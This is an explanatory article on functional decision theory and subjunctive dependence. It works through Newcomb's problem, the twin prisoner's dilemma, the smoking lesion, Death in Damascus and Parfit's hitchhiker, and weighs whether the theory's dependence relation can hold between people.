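# Subjunctive dependence and whether functional decision theory applies to people

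## Background: choosing when someone has predicted the choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its rival schools agree about most everyday choices but disagree when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause, especially when someone has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction before the agent chooses.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a proposal for such cases. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure, the process that turns its beliefs, aims and observations into a choice. They say the agent should take into account everything that would differ if that output differed, including other people's predictions of it. They call the relation between the output and these things subjunctive dependence. Its exact definition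 is still disputed, as is whether it ever holds between two people.

FDT has two older rivals. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle on which CDT and EDT disagree, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent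 may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Decision theorists say that one option "dominates" another when it does better whatever the state of the world, and dominance seems to be a conclusive reason to take both boxes.

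Dominance reasoning is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts. Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as unrelated to studying. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "independent" means. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, while requiring causal independence leads to CDT. The contents of box B are causally independent of the agent's choice but not probabilistically independent of it, because the choice is very good evidence of what the predictor did.

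### The two calculations

On both theories an agent ranks acts by expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and add up the results. The theories differ over the words "its probability if". For EDT this is an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the news that the agent does *a*. Let a dollar count as one unit of value, and let the predictor be 99% accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then:

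One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, but their own probabilities give $990,000, which they also state a few pages later for an FDT agent in the same position. The slip does not affect the ranking.) However, a probability conditional on an act is undefined if the agent gives that act no chance, so an agent already certain of two-boxing could not calculate the expected value of one-boxing, and would two-box.

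For CDT the formula has the same shape:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The expression do(a) means that the agent's act is set to *a* as if by hand, and that only the things the act causes change along with it. Box B is not among them. Write *p* for the probability that the box is full, whatever the agent takes that to be:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

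Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 for every value of *p*. The predictor's accuracy has dropped out of the sum altogether.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Schwarz objects that a friend who had seen inside box B and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whether box B was full or empty. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and one-boxing goes against it. He compares the one-boxers' wealth to that of business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't get rich by upgrading their tickets. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which decision the agent makes, not to how the agent reaches it, and that any agent can have the million by predictably taking one box.

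Weirich notes that causal decision theorists may accept that a rational person who foresaw the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box. But they still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the predictor has left. FDT's defenders refuse to evaluate the disposition and the act separately, and much of the later argument is about whether they are justified in refusing.

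Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, about 31% accepted or leaned towards one box and about 39% towards two. Among the decision theorists in the sample, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, though there were only 48 of them.

### A twin in place of the predictor

Nobody has met a predictor like Newcomb's, but the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't require one. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

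Each player's payoffs are the four sums in the table above, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. A follower of CDT defects because she can't causally affect her twin's choice, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too.

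Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles match exactly. He removes the inessential features of Newcomb's problem in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody needs to make a prediction at all, as long as some process takes place whose result could support one. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the problem. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

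Lewis grants that a fellow prisoner is probably a poor replica, but he shows that the two theories disagree even if the replica is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Suppose the agent expects the replica to match her choice with probability *q*. By EDT's formula, leaving the thousand is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking it is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005.

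When the stakes are the more usual years in prison, the prisoners have to be more alike, though still far less alike than twins. In one of Schwarz's examples, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will do as she does. Under EDT, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so she should stay silent. Under CDT, she should confess, because that saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner does not.

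Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. His result still bears on people because he held that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life and therefore the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems available. But 0.5005 is an evidential threshold, the point at which another person's likely behaviour becomes informative enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. It does not show whether that behaviour depends on the agent's choice in the sense that FDT requires.

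### A correlation that most theorists would ignore

EDT recommends one-boxing and cooperation because it takes into account every correlation between a choice and the world. The standard case against treating all correlations this way is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people there have a lesion that makes them love smoking, and 99% of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

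Most theorists think she should smoke, because she either has the lesion or does not, and abstaining will not remove it. A follower of CDT smokes for this reason. A follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "abstain" in place of "take one box" and "alive" in place of "box B is full".

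They nonetheless want to one-box and to smoke, so they need a difference between the cases. One argument for a difference uses advance commitments. A follower of CDT will accept a binding promise to take one box if it takes effect before the predictor decides, because the predictor consults a model of the agent and the promise therefore greatly improves the agent's chance of getting the million. The same agent will refuse a binding promise not to smoke, even if it takes effect before the cancer spreads, because the lesion doesn't depend on a model of her and the promise would do nothing for her health.

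Yet Yudkowsky and Soares also call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. The lesion works by making people like smoking, so an agent who cannot tell whether she has it must be ignorant of her own desires. If she does notice a craving, the craving is already evidence of the lesion, and lighting up adds no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT, and on it a follower of EDT smokes too. If EDT did advise against smoking, nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, and the correlation that is supposed to deter the agent would not exist. The case is weak evidence that EDT is false, and is best used to illustrate a correlation without any prediction behind it.

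### Intervening on a graph

CDT's do(a) comes from causal models, which use a graph with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Someone who observes a variable also learns about its causes and their other effects. An intervention instead sets the variable's value and erases the arrows leading into it, so it updates only the variables downstream.

The worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* has the same structure as the smoking lesion, but without the noticeable craving. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, which makes her more likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. The probability of each is 90% on deficient days and 10% on other days. When she chooses breakfast, she doesn't know whether she is deficient. She values a banana at 1 unit and a migraine at −20.

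The chance of a migraine is about 65% if we observe Cheryl eating a banana and about 12% if we observe her abstaining. By EDT's formula, eating the banana is therefore worth about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. If we instead intervene and set "banana" by hand, we erase the arrow from the deficiency to the banana, and the chance of a migraine is 26% whether or not she eats it. Eating the banana is then worth −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, a difference of the one unit of pleasure that the banana brings.

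The graph for Newcomb's problem has the same fork. One arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to her act, and another runs to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. An intervention on the act removes the arrow from predisposition to act and does not change what is in the box. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, conclude that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced, because it depends on whether the agent conditions on an event or on an action to bring the event about. If Cheryl were sure that her own choice was an intervention, she would no longer see her breakfast as a sign of anything, and EDT and CDT would agree.

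The graph also shows where a third theory, FDT, could fit. An FDT agent also intervenes, but on the output of her decision procedure, which is upstream of both the act and the prediction. Whoever draws the graph has to add a node for that output and decide which arrows leave it.

### "Source code" said of a person

A computer program's source code is the text that a programmer writes and a machine runs. A predictor who has this text can run a copy of the program and see what the original will do.

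People have no literal source code. When writers on FDT speak of a person's source code, they mean the way the person's brain makes decisions, described as if it were a program. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, comes closest to a literal reading. He defines a "decision algorithm" as a rule that captures an agent's dispositions in deliberating, so that the agent tends to decide in accordance with the rule. He adds that most people cannot inspect their own algorithms, though years of therapy or invasive brain scans might reveal them to a few. Artificial agents, by contrast, may have access to their actual code.

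The source code metaphor can mislead. A brain with fixed dispositions still has to arrive at a choice, partly by weighing the options, so it makes sense to ask what the agent should choose even if a long-dead predictor has already simulated it. One reader, commenting on Casper's essay *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, argued that the question makes no sense in that case because the answer is already in the agent's source code. A harder problem is that it is unclear what would make two people's procedures the same. Two copies of a program are plainly the same program, but two people who think alike still have different brains and histories.

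A follower of EDT treats every correlation between their choice and the world as varying with that choice, while a follower of CDT treats only the effects of the act this way. FDT falls between the two, and the case for it depends on which correlations a person should treat as varying with the choice. A further question is whether people have any such correlations beyond the ordinary effects of their acts.

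## The original view: two systems that compute the same function

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the correlations that count come from shared computation. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. A function, as in mathematics, assigns exactly one output to each possible input. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, describes an agent as a function from goals and past observations to acts. An agent who tosses a coin fits this description if the result of the toss is one of the inputs. If a predictor works out what this function returns, her prediction and the agent's act both depend on the function, though neither causes the other.

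### Two calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

The main example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. They may differ in design, but someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, because the sum has only one answer.

The two calculators would display the same answer even if they had no common cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding the second one on the far side of the universe, where aliens had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

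Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. If it displayed something else, she would write something else, so her writing depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator and another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

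The scribe does not quite fit the definition, since someone who copies a display is not doing addition. She does pass a looser test, because her writing would differ if the output differed. The same question arises about Newcomb's predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor doesn't literally implement the agent's decision function but has an accurate mental representation of it, so that the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. The two tests give the same result if the representation is perfect, but if it is rough, as one person's picture of another usually is, the prediction may pass the looser test and fail the definition.

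The smoking lesion fails both. A lesion doesn't compute what anyone will decide, so an FDT agent treats her chance of cancer as fixed and smokes.

### Changing the type of decision

Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The letter A is one type, and every printed A is a token of it. A CDT agent imagines changing a token, the single act her own body is about to perform, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type, the answer her decision function gives to this problem wherever anything computes it. Both then update whatever depends on the change and hold the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy, saying that it is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence.

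They use the analogy to answer the dominance argument for two-boxing, which holds the prediction fixed while the act changes. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. In their view, every decision theory has its own notion of dominance, based on what it holds fixed, so dominance cannot decide between theories. This point about the argument's premises is fair, but it doesn't show that CDT holds the wrong things fixed.

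For that, they need cases where people generally agree that CDT goes wrong. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) borrows one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has perfectly predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will go there to collect her. She can go to either city for free, or pay $1 to let a truly random coin choose for her. Death cannot predict how the coin will land. She values her life at $1,000.

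According to CDT, nothing she does can change where Death will be. If *p* is her probability that he will be in Damascus, going to Aleppo is worth *p* × $1,000 and staying in Damascus is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000, so the better option is always worth at least $500. The coin costs a dollar and gives her an even chance of survival, so buying it is worth $499. She turns it down and dies for certain. An FDT agent expects to meet Death in whichever city she decides on, so choosing either city is worth nothing to her and she buys the coin. It seems hard to deny that she should buy it, though Soares and Levinstein allow that some version of CDT other than the leading ones might also recommend the coin.

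EDT also recommends the coin, but it differs from FDT in another case. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000. The predictor explains that he sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. If the homeowner follows EDT, she pays, because paying is proof that the house is clean. She pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defence, which weakens the smoking lesion as a case against EDT, does not help here.

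An FDT agent refuses because, in the words of MIRI's announcement, the termites "aren't predicting me". Let *t* be the probability of termites. If her function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 when there are termites. When there are none, the predictor sends the letter and she pays $1,000. Her expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000. If her function returns "refuse", her expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000.

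### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the idea into a formula by changing CDT's in two ways. The agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure instead of on her act, and an observation changes which output she intervenes on:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | One of the acts open to the agent |
| argmaxₐ | The act for which the quantity that follows is greatest |
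| E | Expected value, given what stands after the vertical bar |
| V | The utility of the outcome |
| P | The agent's probabilities for everything in her model of the world, including what various functions return |
| G | A graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally |
| x | What the agent has observed |
| do(…) | An intervention: set this variable by hand and update only what lies downstream of it in G |

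On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the theory recommends. Inside the brackets, it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for that recommendation before she has worked it out. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the symbols inside the brackets to mark the difference. The self-reference is not a problem, because we can refer to a sum without knowing its answer, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

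Ideally, instead of G, the formula would use an operation that takes any logical statement and returns what the world would be like if the statement were true. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of such an operation, partly because the supposition may be logically impossible (a counterpossible). Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what a change in the output would affect.

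### Newcomb's problem by the formula

Their example of an FDT agent is called Fiona. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of her decision procedure to both her act and the prediction. The prediction also depends on whether the predictor is accurate on this occasion, which has a probability of 99%. The prediction determines what is in box B, and her act and the contents of box B determine V. Fiona has observed nothing that bears on the problem, so x drops out.

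She first sets the output to "one box". Her act changes to match, the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing and filled box B becomes 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000. Then she sets the output to "two boxes". The probability that box B is full falls to 0.01, and the expected value falls to $11,000. The first expected value is higher, so her procedure returns "one box" and she takes one box.

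Fiona does the same arithmetic as a follower of EDT but, unlike that follower, she can calculate the value of taking two boxes even when she is certain that she will take one.

One objection is that if she knows she is a one-boxer and is 99% sure that box B is full, she should take the extra $1,000 at the last moment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine taking both boxes, she must imagine that her procedure returns "two boxes", and in that case box B is probably empty. She doesn't believe that a signal travels back in time from her hand to the predictor. But her choice depends on the arrow in her graph from the procedure's output to the prediction. Without that arrow, the chance of a full box would be the same in both calculations, and taking both boxes would score higher under the same formula.

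### What an observation changes

A CDT agent conditions on what she observes, discarding the possibilities it rules out. In FDT's formula, the observation is part of the name of the variable the agent intervenes on. An agent who sees x intervenes on FDT(P, G, x), and if she had seen y, she would have intervened on FDT(P, G, y). She uses her observation to identify which input her procedure is responding to, without removing the other possibilities from her calculation.

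This has striking results in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

Once she has arrived, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so a follower of either CDT or EDT refuses. A follower who foresees this in the desert cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves her there.

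An FDT agent in the city asks what her procedure should return on the input "I have arrived". The driver's judgement in the desert depended on that same output. If the driver is 99% accurate about payers and refusers alike, the expected costs are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

So she pays, although she is already safe from the $1,000,000 loss. For the same reason, FDT recommends taking only box B in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the thought of dying in a desert, or of cheating a rescuer, accounts for the difference.

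They argue partly that the agent would have been glad to bind herself in advance to paying, and that if binding herself would have been rational, so is acting as if she had. But they rely mostly on results, since only agents who would pay get out of the desert. A critic can accept this and still object that the average outcome includes people the driver left behind, and the agent deciding whether to pay is not one of them.

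Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite consistent about observations. When they work through the transparent boxes, they write "box B is full" twice, once in the variable's name and once as a condition on the expected value. Taken literally, the condition would exclude every case in which the box is empty, and taking both boxes would win by $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. They ignore the condition in their arithmetic and get the answer they want, which is also what the formula gives without it.

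### What Yudkowsky and Soares leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how an agent could learn the graph G. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they are not sure that graphs like Pearl's can represent logical dependence at all.

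The gap matters more in some problems than in others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a version of CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and the arrows are logical instead of physical. In Newcomb's problem, the first change is enough to recommend one box, because physical and logical arrows give the same graph. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the second change also matters, because an FDT agent treats her twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own. The paper concludes that logical arrows of this kind would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. If so, FDT is least developed for problems like the twin prisoner's dilemma, which matter most between strangers, who may think alike without either having studied the other.

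If the predictor's model has flaws, or the agent is not fully deterministic, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the dependence is weaker but still there. Calculators also make errors, for example when a cosmic ray hits a circuit, but one calculator's display is still a good guide to another's. Fiona's graph likewise represents the predictor's errors as random faults in an otherwise exact copy. On that graph, she should take one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, the same threshold as EDT's.

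But a predictor can also be right 99% of the time without anything like a faulty copy, by using a much cruder method that happens to agree with the agent that often. She is then computing a different function, so on the strict definition her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to draw the graph in her case. Most human predictors are probably more like her than like a faulty copy.

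They also don't say what a function is, and they take no position on the metaphysical status of computations or logical objects. In a footnote they explain that they refer to a shared logical object only for simplicity, and could have said instead that the decision-makers depend on each other. This matters little for calculators, since everyone agrees on what a calculator computes, but it is much less clear which function a brain computes.

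### What the formula asks of a person

The variable in the formula is the output of FDT for one specific combination of probabilities, graph and observations. One person's choice can depend on another's in this way only if both people compute the formula with the same inputs.

Nobody does this calculation, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede would be intractable with a realistic model of the world. They study ideal agents because they expect limited agents who approximate the three theories to show similar strengths and weaknesses.

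*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, an essay on FDT and its close relative updateless decision theory, gives a reason to doubt this. Two limited agents will take different shortcuts, so they will run different approximations of the theory. A correct graph has a separate variable for each approximation, with arrows leading to both from the ideal theory. An agent who intervenes on her own variable cuts the arrow into it and leaves the other agent's variable unchanged. She therefore treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. Two near-twins who both admire FDT would each get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

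She might hope that the two approximations are the same. Suppose she gives this a probability of *s*, and otherwise takes the other agent's choice to be independent of hers. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, cooperating gains her an expected *s* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she does better by cooperating if *s* is greater than one in a thousand. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* rejects this argument because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, perhaps infinitely many, that the probability of an exact match would be too low. Whether it is too low depends on how finely one distinguishes between approximations, which the same-function definition does not settle. The essay proposes replacing the intervention with a conditional probability, so that one approximation's output is evidence about the other's. This restores cooperation between sufficiently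 similar agents, but it also brings back the evidential reasoning that FDT was supposed to improve on.

Identical inputs are a separate requirement, and even perfect copies can fail it. In *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an agent and her clone play a prisoner's dilemma in which one of them learns that she is the "guard" and the other that she is the "inmate". The payoffs differ slightly:

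| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard intervenes on FDT(P, G, guard) and the inmate on FDT(P, G, inmate). These are different variables, and neither is downstream of the other, because a function can return one act for guards and another for inmates. Each clone therefore treats the other's choice as independent of her own. Defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does, so they end up with −1 and 0 when they could have had 3 and 4.

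This problem can be fixed by having the agent choose a policy, a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in footnotes that their preferred version of FDT works this way. The clones then choose between plans such as "cooperate in either role" and "defect in either role". Because they choose from the same list with the same procedure, they choose the same plan and cooperate. The essay's author accepted this after a reader pointed out the footnote.

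Agents who choose policies don't need identical observations, but their P and G must still match. Clones can easily meet this condition, but it is hard for anyone else to. P covers V, so it includes the agent's aims as well as her expectations, and Yudkowsky and Soares assign a different P to an agent who likes smoking than to one who doesn't. One could extend this fix by treating everything a person has learned as an observation, but two people would still need to share their aims, their picture of what depends on what, and whatever expectations they had before they learned anything.

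Even a single person may not meet the requirement from one week to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and values skipping a session at $1,000. A CDT agent always skips, because today's session is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones. Fiona, the FDT agent, goes because she expects to make the same decision next week if there are "no relevant differences" between the two decisions. Under the published formula, however, any difference in what she has observed, relevant or not, makes next week's decision a different variable. Choosing a policy solves this problem only while her goals and her model of the world stay the same.

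Unlike a twin, a predictor does not need to share the agent's beliefs or aims, because she can treat them as data and work out what the agent would do given them. People do this when they guess how a friend with different politics will vote. But under the strict definition, the predictor's model must compute the friend's decision function, and a rough idea of how someone thinks is unlikely to do that.

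### Looser wording in *Cheating Death in Damascus*

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the journal version of the 2017 conference paper, also defines subjunctive dependence through several implementations of the same mathematical function, which give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. However, the details of its account require less of a person than the formula does.

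They first state the theory with a variable called MyAlgorithm(input), which stands for the agent's own procedure, whatever it is. Someone else's behaviour can therefore depend on how a person decides even if she isn't computing FDT's formula. They switch to a variable for FDT itself only because they are mainly interested in agents who follow the theory. The inputs still include the agent's probabilities, utilities and observations. However, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the twin need only run a "close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, and the predictions of someone with a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should still vary with her decisions.

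The two versions also differ on how a predictor can work. In 2017 Soares and Levinstein wrote that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent or a similar one. In the journal version, Death may know nothing about how the traveller thinks and look up her location in an appointment book. If she believes the book is reliable, then on their view its contents depend on her decision procedure. A book computes nothing, so it cannot satisfy the same-function definition. It can qualify only as the scribe does, because its contents would have been different if her procedure's output had been different.

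Reliable prediction alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence, however. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on her decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives no general rule for distinguishing cases like the appointment book from cases like eye colour. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they need one, and that nobody yet has a full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough.

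*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) loosens the relation further. Its variable is FDT(x), where x is the whole problem the agent faces. An agent who supposes a different output also updates her beliefs about any decision functions "correlated with our own". Two people's decision functions could easily be correlated. But FDT began as a way to respect some correlations and ignore others, so if it includes correlated procedures, it needs a rule for which correlations between procedures count.

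## The source-code view: correlations that the choice of code cannot confound

Stephen Casper's essay *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* proposes that the correlation between a prediction and an agent's choice counts if the prediction would have been different had the agent been running different source code. The predictor need not compute anything that the agent computes.

The rule responds to an objection from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that Newcomb's predictor could succeed without running the agent's algorithm or having anything like a representation of it. She might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She might know how the agent has acted in the past. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green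 is the agent's favourite colour and hard to resist. A Newcomb problem requires only that she do better than chance. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat most such predictions as mere statistical correlation, and would therefore recommend taking both boxes.

FDT's defenders could accept that result, as Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill in a comment. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation. Casper thinks MacAskill is right about some predictors and wrong about others, and that we can tell them apart by thinking about choosing code.

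### Choosing code instead of an act

Casper starts from the view that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run, not what the agent should do with some unpredictable free will. An agent facing an accurate predictor is predictable, and will do whatever its code makes it do. If the predictor foresaw two-boxing, box B is empty and the agent can do no better than take both boxes. So in Casper's view, the mistake that followers of CDT make is following CDT in the first place, not taking both boxes.

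An agent can use CDT itself to choose the code. Casper gives no formula, but CDT's own will do, with a piece of code *c* in place of the act:

EU(c) = Σ P(o | do(code = c)) × U(o)

The code was there before the prediction and helped to cause it, so an intervention on the code changes both the act and the contents of box B. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing and two-boxing code are worth exactly what Fiona's two outputs were, so one-boxing code is better. This involves no backward causation, because the code is a common cause of the prediction and the act, much as Cheryl's potassium deficiency is a common cause of her eating bananas and her migraines. The reasoning is still causal, but it is about what kind of agent to be, which is why Casper calls FDT a "meta-causal" theory and regrets that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't name it that.

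This is a good answer to the objection that FDT needs backward causation. It is a weaker argument for taking one box, because causal decision theorists already accept that agents do better if they become one-boxers before the prediction. Schwarz says that people who commit themselves in advance turn their future selves into automata that carry out the plan without deciding anything. That leaves open what an agent who does get to decide should do. An argument for FDT must add that an agent should deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz counts FDT among a family of theories that take this step.

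### Which correlations survive a choice of code

On Casper's definition, a predictor subjunctively depends on an agent, A, to the extent that her predictions rest on correlations that "cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs". Casper means that a choice of code confounds a correlation if it breaks that correlation. This is looser than the statistical usage, in which a confounder is a hidden third factor that makes one thing appear to affect another.

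Casper's example of a breakable correlation is a fuller version of the eye-colour case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box and 99% of blue-eyed people take two, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. She is right 99% of the time, as often as the predictor in the original problem. If we choose the code for a brown-eyed agent, Box B will be full whatever we choose, so two-boxing code collects $1,001,000 and one-boxing code $1,000,000. For a blue-eyed agent the box will be empty, so two-boxing code collects $1,000 and one-boxing code nothing. Two-boxing code is better for both agents, and installing it in the brown-eyed one makes the prediction false. Choosing the code can therefore break the correlation, so on Casper's definition the prediction does not depend on the agent.

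A different predictor watches how the agent behaves, perhaps in other Newcomb problems, and makes an informed guess about its code. She doesn't know what function the agent computes and never simulates it. But if the agent had been running different code, she would have seen different behaviour and made a different prediction. Her prediction therefore depends on the agent, and the best code takes one box. Casper believed that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition left this predictor out.

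The words "to the extent" make dependence a matter of degree. Let *d* be the amount by which installing one-boxing code instead of two-boxing code raises the probability that box B is full. An agent with one-boxing code gains an expected *d* × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so one-boxing code is better whenever *d* is more than 0.001. Suppose a predictor relies on eye colour nine times out of ten, and otherwise on a record of behaviour that always reveals the agent's code. Then *d* is 0.1, and the agent gains an expected $100,000 from one-boxing code at a cost of $1,000.

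Lewis's threshold for EDT gives the same number. A predictor who is right with probability 0.5005 about both kinds of agent fills the box for 50.05% of one-boxers and 49.95% of two-boxers, a difference of 0.001. But EDT counts any difference between the two groups, while Casper counts only one that the choice of code would produce. For the predictor who relies entirely on eye colour, the difference between the groups is 0.98 and *d* is zero.

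This test gives different results for MacAskill's examples. Nationality works like eye colour, because running different code wouldn't change whether an agent is Scottish. The predictor who knows how the agent has acted is the same as Casper's second predictor. The result for the green box depends on how the predictor chose the colour. If she learned the agent's favourite colour by watching the agent, an agent running different code might have shown a different favourite and led her to a different prediction. If she paints every box green because most people like green, an agent whose code ignores colour will make her prediction wrong but won't change it.

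The nationality case also shows how artificial the test is when applied to people. If Scots do tend to take one box, presumably something about growing up in Scotland gave them that way of deciding, so the correlation does run through their "code". Casper's test discounts it because the imagined choice of code overrides whatever upbringing produced, just as an intervention in a causal graph removes the arrows leading into a variable. That is a natural way to think when designing an agent, but it is less obviously right for a person, who, as the researcher Rohin Shah objected, has no control over the code.

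### The Bomb case

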